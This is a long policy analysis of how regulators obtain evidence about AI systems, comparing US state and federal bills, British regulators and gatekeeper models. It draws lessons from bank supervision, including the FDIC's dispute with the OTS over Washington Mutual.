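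The same powers soften the effect of the reporting laws. If the Office of Emergency Services did not share an incident report, California's Attorney General could still demand the underlying records from the developer, but only if someone had mentioned the incident.

### Federal bills and private evaluators

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

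The FRONTIER Act would give the deepest access to private evaluators. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this evaluator would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time". Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier draft would have given evaluators only "sufficient access to company materials". The new wording is better for them because a company could spend a long time disputing what is "sufficient".

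An evaluator that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. For lesser problems, the government would depend on the evaluator's reports. The summary describes no general power for Commerce officials to read the company's records themselves, so the evaluator would in effect control what evidence they saw, even though the developer would be its client.

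The sponsors evidently saw this problem. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require licence applicants to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. An evaluator would also lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give evaluators a strong reason to record problems. Neither the Office of Emergency Services nor DIGIT has a similar incentive to pass on what it learns.

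The bill would also give reports to any state attorney general who opted in, and let them sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. Incident reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce. The bill's definition of an incident is wider than California's and includes loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The July hacking incident would therefore fit much more easily, assuming the research model was large enough to be covered.

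In exchange, states could no longer impose their own rules on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists the California and New York laws as targets, along with Illinois's SB 315. IAPP's *A view from DC* says SB 315 differs mainly in requiring independent third-party audits. Generally applicable laws would remain in force, and these should include the laws behind most attorney general subpoenas.

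A rival bill is further from becoming law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment, whereas the FRONTIER Act's deadline depends on when the evaluator determines that the risk exists. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found such a risk in the second week of a three-month assessment might not have to report it until 72 hours after the assessment ended.

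In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

### Britain

The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, probably has the best technical access to AI models of any British public body, but the weakest legal claim to it. It relies on developers agreeing to provide models for testing. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A company can legally refuse, or allow a few days of testing instead of a few weeks.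 The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to fix the problems it finds, and it has no statutory duty to report them to the bodies that can.

Section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order companies to provide any information it needs for its online safety work. Ofcom can require a company to run a test, or to let officials watch remotely as an algorithm runs. It can use this power only for its online safety duties, which cover services such as social media and search engines but not recruitment software.

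The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can investigate a wider range of AI systems, because almost any system that judges people has to process their personal data. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can order a company to answer questions and can inspect its premises, documents and data processing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a power to require people to attend interviews. In the hiring case, the Commissioner could demand the applicants' scores from both the chain and the software firm when investigating whether they used personal data fairly.

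Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission is also better placed than the invented equality body. Under the Equality Act 2006, it can investigate an employer that it suspects may have acted unlawfully, and it can order the production of documents once the investigation is open. It can do this without another agency's help, and nine complaints might well be enough to raise the required suspicion.

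British regulators face difficulty when one holds information that another could use. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum is voluntary and has no legal powers, and membership doesn't change what the four may tell each other. Each has its own secrecy law: section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 for Ofcom, section 132 of the Data Protection Act for the Commissioner, Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 for the competition authority, and section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 for the financial regulator. All four laws make unauthorised disclosure a criminal offence, but their exceptions differ.

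Suppose Ofcom is examining a social network's recommendation system and finds signs that the company infers users' illnesses from what they read. Before sending the file to the Commissioner, Ofcom's lawyers must find an exception that covers both this information and this purpose. The exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it, so a nervous official can lawfully withhold the file. The Commissioner could order the same records directly from the company, but would first have to learn that there was a reason to ask for them.

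### Which forms of gatekeeping are these?

| Arrangement | Status | Who receives evidence | Who enforces | Passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | May |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | DIGIT | Attorney general; DIGIT for registration | May; must consider the attorney general |
| Attorney general subpoenas | Law | Attorney general | Attorney general | Not needed |
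| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Evaluators; Commerce Department | US and opted-in state attorneys general; Commerce for emergency orders | Must, for imminent risks and for states that opt in |
| Anthropic's draft | Unofficial draft | Registered evaluators | Federal government | Must, for listed imminent risks |
| AI Security Institute | Voluntary | The institute | Nobody | No statutory duty |
| Ofcom and the Information Commissioner | Law | Each regulator | Each regulator | May, where a secrecy exception applies |

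An attorney general with subpoena power can get evidence without going through the Office of Emergency Services or DIGIT. The two come closer to being sole gateways for agencies that have no such power over developers. A county health department that wanted to know whether a model had helped somebody make a pathogen would probably depend on one of them choosing to share a report. Under the FRONTIER Act, private evaluators would be the same kind of gateway for the Commerce Department.

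The British regulators are the clearest example of a **secrecy rule**. If California accepted federal reporting in place of its own, a federal agency would hold the reports on the state's behalf, making it something like a **lead authority**. The Equality and Human Rights Commission must meet an access threshold, but this isn't **backup access** because no other authority has to fail first. None of the arrangements has a **first-tier body**.

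The AI Security Institute doesn't fit any of the five forms, because the company whose model it wants to test, rather than another authority, decides whether to give it access.

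## How can routing requests through one agency help or hinder detection?

The European Commission defended the new route for rights authorities' requests mostly as a way to clarify cooperation. A better argument is that an equality body may find more harm if it gets a technical file through a skilled intermediary than if it gets the file directly and can't interpret it. But the intermediary can also lose evidence, so the route could either improve or weaken detection.

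### The case for a gateway

Ireland named nine rights authorities. If all 27 EU countries had named nine, 243 public bodies could write to one software firm about the same hiring tool, each with its own questions and deadline. A firm with forty staff would probably answer some late and others badly. With one gateway agency per country, the firm would have at most 27 correspondents, and a gateway agency that already had the file could answer without contacting the firm. There is some evidence that overlap is expensive. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of public-private partnerships in China, found that contractors' compliance costs tended to be higher where agencies overlapped.

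A gateway also limits the number of copies of a secret file. The gatekeeper can pay for secure storage and cleared staff, which a small equality body may not be able to afford. This could help detection as well as the company, because a firm that trusts the recipient might willingly hand over its training data instead of a summary.

The gatekeeper may also have more technical skill than the bodies that send it requests. An equality body with two lawyers and no analyst may never match the scores in the hiring software's logs with the ages in the chain's personnel files. An authority that examines recruitment software every month would know that graduation year reveals a person's age, and would notice if a log lacked a column that other firms' logs have. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper about banks, makes the general argument that a large central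 supervisor gains from economies of scale and a broader view. The broader view may be worth more than the technical skill, because if an equality body, a data protection authority and a labour inspectorate each ask about the same software within a few months, only the gatekeeper sees all three requests.

The last advantage is consistency. Two bodies could analyse the same log and reach opposite conclusions because one counted applicants over forty as older and the other counted those over fifty. A single technical team would avoid this up to a point. Buch (2025), in *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru*, discusses research on American bank examiners who rotate between banks and may rate the same bank differently. The examiners' judgement improved forecasts but also added noise. Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, says European supervisors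 limit this noise by starting from an automatic score, adjusting it only within a set range, and having an independent directorate compare the result with those of similar banks. Without checks like these, a single agency's findings might look consistent only because nobody else had examined the evidence.

Most of these benefits don't require the gateway to be compulsory. The notices required by the 2024 text of Article 77 would have let the market surveillance authority spot duplicates and patterns. Confidentiality duties apply to a rights authority however it gets the file. A skilled agency can lend an analyst to an equality body that has obtained its own documents. So the arguments are strong for a well-staffed central agency, but weaker for forbidding other bodies to go around it. Secrecy is the main exception, since each additional recipient adds some risk.

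### How a gatekeeper can lose evidence

Outright refusal produces a letter that the requesting body can challenge, so it is the easiest failure to see and may well be the least common. Delay is harder to challenge. If the retail chain's 2,000 applicants were one year's intake, about ten more older people would lose an interview because of the software during every four months of correspondence.

An agency can filter out important evidence without acting in bad faith. An official who has to reduce a 400-page file to what is "relevant" may drop the appendix on career gaps because it doesn't mention age. The equality body would have seen that the appendix mattered, but it can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists. Expert filtering also has some value, since a small office may not get through 400 unexplained pages.

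A gateway can also discourage requests. An equality body that expects to wait six months for a partial file may spend its limited staff time on a case about wheelchair access instead, where it can see the problem for itself. This loss would not appear in any count of refusals, because the request was never made. The loss may also grow over time, because staff who never handle raw files don't learn what to look for in them and so depend more on the gatekeeper's expertise.

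The most awkward case is when the evidence would embarrass the gatekeeper. Suppose the market surveillance authority examined the hiring software in 2027 and found its paperwork in order. In 2028 the equality body asks for the file, which contains a table that should have prompted concern a year earlier. The official who handles the request may be the one who missed the table. Most officials would probably send it anyway, but this one has more reason than usual to read the request narrowly, in a case where an outside check would be particularly useful.

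### An invented example in numbers

The calculation below combines these gains and losses, using invented figures. Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds when a system is causing harm, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Direct access | Gateway | Gateway with better analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body makes a request | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gatekeeper grants it | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
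| Company replies in full | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gatekeeper passes on everything | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Someone recognises the harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Chance of detection** | **0.27** | **0.19** | **0.27** |

With direct access, the equality body detects 27 of every 100 harmful systems. A gateway that only forwards documents reduces this to 19, even though it grants most requests and rarely leaves anything out. If the gatekeeper's expertise raises the chance of recognising harm from 0.5 to 0.7, the figure returns to 27.

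In general, if the gatekeeper grants a request with probability $g$ and relays the evidence faithfully with probability $f$, its expertise must raise recognition from $r$ to at least

$$\frac{r}{g \times f}$$

for the gateway to break even. Here that is 0.5 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.69. The requirement gets harder to meet quite quickly. If the gatekeeper granted 60% of requests and relayed 80% of those faithfully, it would have to recognise harm more than 100% of the time, so no amount of skill would make up for what it lost.

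The chance of a request, in the first row, deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the trouble of using the gateway reduced that chance from 0.6 to 0.4, the gateway with better analysis would detect only 18 systems in 100. Detection would also fall to 18 in 100 if delays let companies delete their logs and the chance of a full reply fell from 0.9 to 0.6. But a gatekeeper with a simple form and a helpful contact person might raise the chance of a request to 0.8, and detection would then be 36 in 100, well above direct access.

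An average grant rate can hide a much lower rate in cases where the gatekeeper's own record is at stake. If these are one case in ten, an average of 0.8 could mean a rate of 0.35 in these cases and 0.85 in the rest. With better analysis, the gateway would still detect 27% of harmful systems overall, the same as with direct access, but it would detect 29% of the ordinary ones and only 12% of those the gatekeeper had already overlooked.

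### What a second route adds

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government, which reformers tend to see as waste, can protect the public when a single agency fails. Suppose the equality body can use both the gateway and a direct power under national law, each route detects 27% of harmful systems, and the routes fail independently. Both routes miss a system with probability 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53, so together they detect 47%, which is 20 more per 100 harmful systems than one route detects alone.

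In practice the two routes would share some weaknesses. Both begin when the same equality body becomes suspicious, which happens for only 60 of every 100 harmful systems, so a second route can't help with the other 40. Allowing for that, the two routes together detect 42 of the 100.

The two routes may also share a source. If the provider never tested for age in 30% of cases, its file in those cases would contain nothing that could reveal the harm, even to an expert. The gatekeeper's 0.7 would then mean that it recognised the harm whenever the file showed it. Both routes would miss the harm in the other 30%, and combined detection would drop to 37. The second route would add 10 detections, half as many as in the simple calculation. A route that used different evidence, such as applicants' own data or a test with paired applications, would add more than a second reading of the same file.

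Agencies may also work less hard when they know another agency is looking. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled agencies that have their own policy preferences and choose their own effort, two features that Landau's argument left out. Extra agencies can help a government whose aims differ from theirs. They help less if even one agency has aims close to the government's, and several agencies can do worse than one if each leaves the work to the others. In the invented example, if two independent authorities each cut their detection rate from 27% to 14%, assuming the other would catch the rest, they would detect 26% between them, slightly less than one authority alone.

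Ting also found that a government may not need a second agency if it can take the job away from the first. A gatekeeper that could lose its role over slow replies might behave much like one with a rival. But this threat is hard to use when nobody can see which harms the gatekeeper has missed.

### Why an agency may look less hard for someone else

The calculation treats each probability as fixed, but officials decide how hard to look, and this may depend on what another agency will do with their findings. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models this problem in bank supervision. Local supervisors inspect banks and report to a central supervisor, which alone decides whether to take over a bank that has taken too much risk. The local supervisors always report truthfully, so they choose only how much effort to put into finding out. In the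 hiring case, the market surveillance authority is like the local supervisor because it can inspect, and the equality body is like the central supervisor because it wants to act on the findings.

Each bank in the model funds one unit of investment with capital $k$ and deposits $1-k$. It chooses $q$, the probability that the investment pays off. Safer investments earn less when they succeed, namely $R - \tfrac{b}{2}q$, where $R$ and $b$ are constants. If the investment fails, deposit insurance covers the depositors and the bank loses only its capital. Left alone, the bank therefore chooses

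$$\hat q = \frac{R-(1-k)}{b}$$

and a bank with little capital takes big risks. A supervisor also counts the cost of failure to everybody else, $\beta$ for each unit of deposits that it has to repay, and would prefer the safer choice

$$q^* = \frac{R+(1-k)(\beta-1)}{b}$$

But taking over a bank has a cost too, $C$, which might be damage to the supervisor's reputation or the loss of a national champion. The supervisor therefore intervenes only if the bank falls far enough short of the preferred choice:

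$$\frac{b}{2}\,(q^*-q)^2 > C$$

This sets the standard that banks must meet to be left alone. A bank slightly below the standard will usually make its investments safer. A bank with very little capital would have to give up too much profit, so it ignores the standard and hopes nobody inspects it. The supervisor can't identify these banks without inspecting them, and more thorough inspections cost more.

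If the central supervisor has a lower $C$ than the local one, it is readier to intervene, and the local supervisor's response depends on the size of the difference. In one of Carletti and colleagues' numerical examples, the local supervisor's $C$ is 0.25. The second row below comes from solving their equations with a central $C$ of 0.20.

| Who decides | Cost of intervention to the decider | Banks that ignore the standard | Chance that an inspection reveals a bank's risks |
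|---|---|---|---|
| Local supervisor | 0.25 | 9% | 4.1% |
| Central supervisor with similar aims | 0.20 | 15% | 5.4% |
| Central supervisor with very different aims | 0.126 | 35% | 1.5% |

When the aims are similar, the tougher standard leads more banks to give up on compliance. The local supervisor would also want to take over all of these banks, so it has more banks worth catching and inspects more. Carletti and colleagues believed this result was new because earlier work on delegation had not considered how the supervised firms would react.

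When the two supervisors' aims are very different, 35% of banks ignore the standard. The local supervisor would like to intervene in only about half of these banks, but whatever it finds goes to a central supervisor that will intervene in all of them. Inspecting may therefore lead to an intervention the local supervisor doesn't want, so it inspects less. The same equations also have a solution in which it stops inspecting altogether and the banks behave as if they had no supervisor. In that case, the central supervisor would do better to give the decision back to the local one.

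The effect on the banks themselves is small in this example. The average chance that an investment pays off, after any interventions, falls from 67.2% to 66.8%. The numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate its size in any real banking system.

The decrease in inspection carries over to AI more readily than the increase. The increase depends on firms openly giving up on a tougher standard, and it isn't obvious that software firms would do this because an equality body had become involved. The decrease requires only an official who expects to dislike what follows from an inspection. A market surveillance authority that has spent two years helping a local software firm comply with the AI Act may not want to produce the evidence for a lawsuit against it. The authority would probably still forward an existing technical file. The temptation to hold back is stronger when the equality body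 requests a new test, because the authority has to do the work itself and can test superficially without breaking a rule.

Carletti and colleagues point to features of European banking supervision that should reduce the problem. The European Central Bank can take over direct supervision of any bank in the system, which gives local supervisors a reason to be diligent. Backup access for an equality body might work like this power, even if the body seldom used it. The European Central Bank's officials also lead inspection teams with staff from several countries. These joint teams look like the closest counterpart to the equality body's right to be closely involved in testing.

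### When the gatekeeper's word is the only evidence

A gatekeeper may not report everything it finds. Holthausen and Rønde (2004), in *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, modelled national supervisors who must decide together whether to close a multinational bank. Each cares only about its own country, and they communicate by "cheap talk", meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the other side can't check. Unless their interests match perfectly, they cannot reach the best decision, and the outcome gets worse as their interests diverge. The revised version (Rønde and Holthausen, 2005) shows that the supervisors close some banks that should stay open and keep others open that should close.

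The hiring case could go wrong in the same way. The gap between younger and older applicants is eight percentage points. Suppose the gatekeeper thinks only a gap of ten points justifies action, while the equality body would act on five. The gatekeeper writes that it found "no serious disparity", which is true by its own standard. The equality body knows that the gatekeeper tolerates larger gaps, so it discounts the letter, but it still can't tell whether the gap is one point or nine.

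The equality body can recalculate the rates itself from a log file, so the cheap-talk problem applies mainly to summaries, assurances and statements that no relevant records exist. This is a good reason to want the raw files as well as an explanation, as IHREC did, although a gatekeeper can still choose which files to send.

Rønde and Holthausen also find that giving the decision to a supranational supervisor can improve it, even if that supervisor lacks the national supervisors' information, especially when national interests are far apart. Having the right aims may matter more than being well informed. For AI oversight, this suggests that an equality body might sometimes be right to open a case on limited evidence, even when a better-informed gatekeeper sees no problem.

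### Same banks, same rules, different examiners

It is hard to tell from data whether one agency is more lenient than another, because agencies usually supervise different firms. If one finds fewer problems, its firms may be better run. State-chartered banks in the United States allow a better comparison. Under rules that followed the Riegle Act of 1994, state and federal examiners took turns examining the same bank, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. The bank could not choose who came next, and the timetable did not depend on its condition.

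*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), the draft of a study published in 2014, used this rotation to compare the two kinds of examiner. It analyzed 45,102 observations from 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Both kinds of examiner used the same criteria to rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). The researchers compared each bank only with itself and allowed for conditions in each quarter, so they could separate the examiner's influence from the bank's quality.

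Federal ratings were on average 0.095 points worse than state ratings, roughly as if federal examiners had marked one bank in ten a full grade lower. The gap is about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%, and the federal share rose to 69% for downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

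The gap also grew when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment widened it by about half, which fits the idea that state examiners worried about local jobs and lending. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, tended to give ratings closer to the federal ones. The 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* listed capture by the banking industry as one explanation. By 2013 the researchers found no support for corruption, and examiners in lenient states were less likely to move on to jobs in finance.

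The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) objected strongly to the first version in a letter, arguing that state and federal examiners coordinate so closely that a rating rarely belongs to one agency. If so, the gap between their ratings is more surprising, because coordination should narrow it. Its second objection is harder to answer. CSBS rejected the presumption that the harsher rating must be correct, since state examiners may understand local conditions that a federal examiner misses.

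Agarwal and colleagues tried to show that leniency was harmful. A bank whose past federal ratings had been much harsher than its state ratings was more likely to become a "problem bank" later, and a one-standard-deviation larger gap raised the likelihood by 40%. But a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so both the gap and the outcome depend on supervisors' judgements. More lenient states also had higher rates of bank failure, which is better evidence of real trouble, although those states may have differed in other ways. Together, the results make it plausible that state examiners were too soft on average, but they don't show that the federal examiner was right about any particular bank.

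The study also tests the argument about duplicate demands. Before the rotation began, banks had both state and federal oversight in every examination cycle. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that switched to alternating examinations with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The switch reduced the banks' expenses relative to their income, as its supporters had hoped. Ratings also became more favourable by 0.081 points, and banks reported fewer bad loans. The loans may really have improved, but the researchers' explanation is that the tougher examiner now came only half as often. Removing duplication seems to have saved money and weakened supervision.

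The lesson for AI oversight is that two agencies can apply identical rules to the same firm and disagree in a predictable direction. A market surveillance authority with few trained staff, or one that worries about a struggling local software industry, might judge the hiring file more leniently than the equality body would. The size of the gap between the bank examiners doesn't carry over to AI oversight, because both sets of examiners could enter the bank and look at its loans. The study therefore measures how they judged the evidence and can't show how much a gatekeeper would have kept from them.

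A government could collect better data on AI fairly cheaply. It could pick some hiring systems at random, give the full file on each to both the market surveillance authority and the equality body, and have each agency record its conclusion before seeing the other's. It could also compare each full file with what the gatekeeper would have sent in answer to an ordinary request.

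## What happened when financial supervisors depended on other bodies for evidence?

For decades, financial supervisors have had to get evidence through other bodies, and after a big collapse investigators often publish the letters in which one agency asked another for it. Two collapses left unusually full records. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008, after its deposit insurer had spent three years negotiating with another regulator over access. Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020. A private panel had been examining its accounts, and the national regulator could take over only if it seriously doubted the panel's work.

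### A power that needed permission

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails, using a fund that the banks pay into. It could lose money if any insured bank fails, but it directly supervises only some. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), then part of the US Treasury, was the primary regulator of Washington Mutual. It inspected the bank and could order it to change.

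By law, the FDIC's board could order a "special examination" of any insured bank, without the OTS's consent, when it needed to know the bank's condition for insurance purposes. But the head of the OTS sat on that five-member board, as did the head of the agency that regulates national banks. Since 1995, the board had let FDIC staff start these examinations themselves only if the bank's primary regulator agreed; otherwise, staff had to make a case to the board. The FDIC Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found in its *Follow-up Audit of the FDIC's Use of Special Examination Authority* (2002) that staff hesitated to go to the board without substantial proof.

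In January 2002 the FDIC and the other bank regulators agreed on when the FDIC would use the power. It could examine a bank that posed a "heightened risk" to the fund, meaning one that was short of capital or rated 3, 4 or 5. The primary regulator sets this rating, using the same scale as in the examiner-rotation study, where 5 is the worst. For a bank rated 1 or 2, the FDIC could ask to join an examination if it saw "material deteriorating conditions" or other developments that might soon put the bank in trouble. The primary regulator decided whether the request met this test, and the heads of the two agencies settled any dispute.

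The terms also required the FDIC, once it was inside, to rely on the primary regulator's work as far as possible, and allowed it to station only one examiner of its own at each of the eight largest banks, including Washington Mutual.

The FDIC had backup access to Washington Mutual only if the bank's risk was high enough, and whether it met that threshold depended largely on the rating given by the regulator that controlled access. In their *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General called this logic circular, because the FDIC had to show a high level of risk to get access but needed access to find out how high the risk was.

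The FDIC had accepted these terms voluntarily. In testimony to the Senate, *Examining the Role of Regulators in the Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), it said that it had made concessions to reach a consensus, and that they had seemed reasonable when banks were very profitable. The other regulators wanted to spare banks a second set of examiners, which is the usual argument for a gateway and a fair one when a bank is healthy.

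### Four years of requests

Until the end of 2004, the FDIC and the OTS worked well together at Washington Mutual. The FDIC was the primary regulator of a smaller bank with the same parent company, and the OTS routinely borrowed FDIC examiners. On 1 January 2005 the parent merged the two banks. The FDIC lost its role as a primary regulator and had to invoke its backup authority to bring in anyone beyond its one resident examiner. That month the bank's managers decided to move from conventional fixed-rate mortgages to riskier lending, including subprime loans, which go to people with weak credit records.

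The OTS granted the FDIC's request in 2005 but denied it access to Long Beach Mortgage, the group's subprime lender, arguing that Long Beach belonged to the parent company, not the bank. In its testimony, the FDIC linked this refusal to a March 2006 examination, so the two accounts probably give different dates for the same episode. The distinction between parent and bank had some legal basis, but it kept the FDIC from seeing the group's riskiest lending.

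In January 2006 an OTS official summarised the agency's position in an email: "Absolutely no FDIC participation on any OTS 1 and 2 rated exams." The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the email as an exhibit to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). The 2002 agreement contained no such rule and allowed for FDIC participation at well-rated banks whose condition was worsening. Under the OTS's reading, the FDIC could not join an examination of such a bank until the OTS itself had downgraded it.

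On 1 September 2006 the OTS refused the FDIC's next request, writing that the FDIC had not shown a regulatory need to take part and had expressed no disagreement with the OTS's findings. The FDIC replied that the agreement didn't require it to disagree with the findings. It would also have had difficulty disagreeing with conclusions about files it had not seen. Officials in Washington took up the dispute, and on 10 November the OTS reversed its decision. The FDIC's resident examiner could work at the bank while the OTS team was there, but had to send every request for information through the OTS's lead examiner.

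The two agencies also had a more mundane dispute at the same time. Washington Mutual had moved to new headquarters, and for four months the OTS did not give the FDIC's examiner a desk there or access to the electronic library of documents that the bank prepared for its regulators. The FDIC got both in late October, again only after the two head offices became involved. Nobody had refused the FDIC either one, so an agency that counted only refusals would have missed this dispute.

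In 2007 the OTS agreed to an FDIC examination of Washington Mutual but would not let the FDIC read the bank's home-loan files. The OTS considered reading them part of supervising the bank, which was its own job, and not part of assessing insurance risk. The FDIC wanted to read the files because it suspected that the bank was ignoring guidance federal regulators had issued in October 2006. Under that guidance, banks were to check that borrowers could afford their full mortgage payments and not just the low introductory ones. The FDIC offered to split the file review with OTS examiners.

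The OTS declined because it was not yet checking the files itself for compliance with the guidance. It had given Washington Mutual more time to adapt, which the FDIC learned only in April 2007. The bank had calculated that full compliance would cut its lending volume by a third. Under the agreement, the FDIC was to rely on the primary regulator's work, but the OTS had done none on this question.

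By 2008 the bank was losing more than $1 billion a quarter. The FDIC asked to send nine examiners. The OTS objected that this was a lot to add to its own team. It agreed to the examination but again withheld the loan files, saying the FDIC could assess the quality of the bank's loans by reading the OTS's working papers.

The FDIC got some access in every year from 2005 to 2008. A table of requests and outcomes would show four requests and four grants, one of them two months late, but the conditions attached to the grants accounted for most of the access the FDIC lost. The most serious loss was access to the loan files, because careless lending was a large part of why the bank failed.

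### Two ratings for one bank

Throughout this period the FDIC kept its own confidential rating, from A (low risk to the insurance fund) to E (serious concern). Its resident examiner prepared the rating each quarter from whatever information was available.

| Period | FDIC's internal rating | OTS's official rating |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 to early 2004 | B | 2 |
| Mid-2004 to early 2007 | B/C | 2 |
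| Mid-2007 to end of 2007 | C | 2 |
| First quarter of 2008 | D | 3, from 27 February |
| Second quarter of 2008 until failure | E | 3, then 4 from 18 September |

The FDIC's rating began to fall nearly four years before the official one. Some of that gap arose because the FDIC's rating was based on possible future losses, while examiners in practice used the official one to describe the bank's present condition.

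By regulation, a bank's insurance risk category depended only on its official rating and its capital. The insurance fund was above its legal target until the end of 2006, so banks in the safest category, including Washington Mutual, paid nothing. From early 2007 to mid-2008 the FDIC charged Washington Mutual about $216 million, but a credit that Congress had given to older contributors reduced what it paid to $51 million. Under the 2007 price list, a well-capitalised bank paid 10 cents a year for every $100 of deposits if it was rated 3 and 28 cents if it was rated 4. If the OTS had given Washington Mutual a 4 before the second quarter of 2008, its bill for that quarter would have been about $145 million instead of $52 million.

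The OTS's rating thus determined both what the insurer could see and what it could charge. The OTS had reason to be careful with that rating because the agency depended on fees from the firms it supervised, and Washington Mutual supplied 12–15% of its revenue. In a 2007 internal email, an OTS official described the bank's chief executive as "my largest constituent assetwise". This doesn't prove that money influenced the rating, and the OTS could argue that a profitable bank with few defaults deserved a 2.

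The agencies finally fought over the rating in 2008. In May the FDIC told the OTS that, by its analysis, the bank would need another $5 billion to survive a severe downturn, on top of the $5 billion its parent was putting in. The OTS rejected the method because it didn't follow standard accounting rules, and the FDIC replied that a stress analysis isn't supposed to follow them. In August the FDIC argued in writing for a rating of 4. When it appealed to the OTS's chief operating officer in September, he replied that regional staff should first finish the dispute procedure. The OTS lowered the rating to 4 on 18 September. By then depositors were withdrawing more than $2 billion on some days, and the OTS closed the bank on 25 September.

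### Would the loan files have changed anything?

The FDIC's behaviour is the best evidence that access was not the main problem, at least before 2008. It never challenged the official rating of 2. Its examiners told the inspectors general they thought the rating was right, because borrowers were still paying and the risks had not yet turned into losses. They also said nobody could have predicted such a sudden fall in house prices or the closure of the market where banks resold their mortgages.

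The FDIC also knew of the danger. In its quarterly report for mid-2005, it noted the growth in subprime lending, the concentration of loans in a few regions and continuing problems with how the bank vetted borrowers, and it warned that the loans might come under stress in a downturn. Rymer (2010), in *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank*, concluded that the FDIC, like the OTS, identified the problems that caused the failure. Rymer was the FDIC's inspector general and had no obvious reason to favor the OTS.

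The OTS had also found problems, and it criticised the bank's lending standards year after year. In its 2004 examination report, it noted that the bank's own quality checks had found critical errors in as many as 57% of the loans in some samples. In the supervisory-incentives model, a local supervisor inspects less when its aims differ from the central supervisor's. The OTS kept inspecting and writing up what it found, but for years it didn't force the bank to act. In 2005 its lead examiner wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" a bank that had not suffered losses.

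Both agencies had detected bad lending by 2005, in the sense that they recognised something was wrong. They had not recognised how much damage it would do, and it is unclear whether they could have learned this from the loan files. A reviewer who pulled a few hundred loans in 2007 could have counted the borrowers who would be unable to pay once the introductory rate ended, and that count would have been hard to dismiss as opinion. But until 2008, the reviewer's agency thought the official rating should wait for actual losses.

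The FDIC also did not use its strongest powers. Its board could have ordered a special examination without the OTS's consent. The FDIC could also have recommended formal enforcement to the OTS and, if the OTS did not act within 60 days, asked its own board to approve FDIC action. Officials considered this briefly in 2008 but decided that persuasion would be easier. A senior FDIC official told the Senate subcommittee that other regulators would have seen independent enforcement as "an act of war". The FDIC got its information through the relationship it was protecting, so dependence on a gatekeeper probably made it more reluctant to use its powers.

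Access mattered more in the last few months, when the FDIC was ready to disagree. In August 2008 one of its staff wrote that the agency had been asking for the bank's forecast balance sheet for months and had only just received it. The staff member added that the FDIC's scepticism was forcing the OTS to look harder at the figures. If this is accurate, the second reviewer made the first work harder, the opposite of the slacking that can occur in Ting's model of duplicate agencies.

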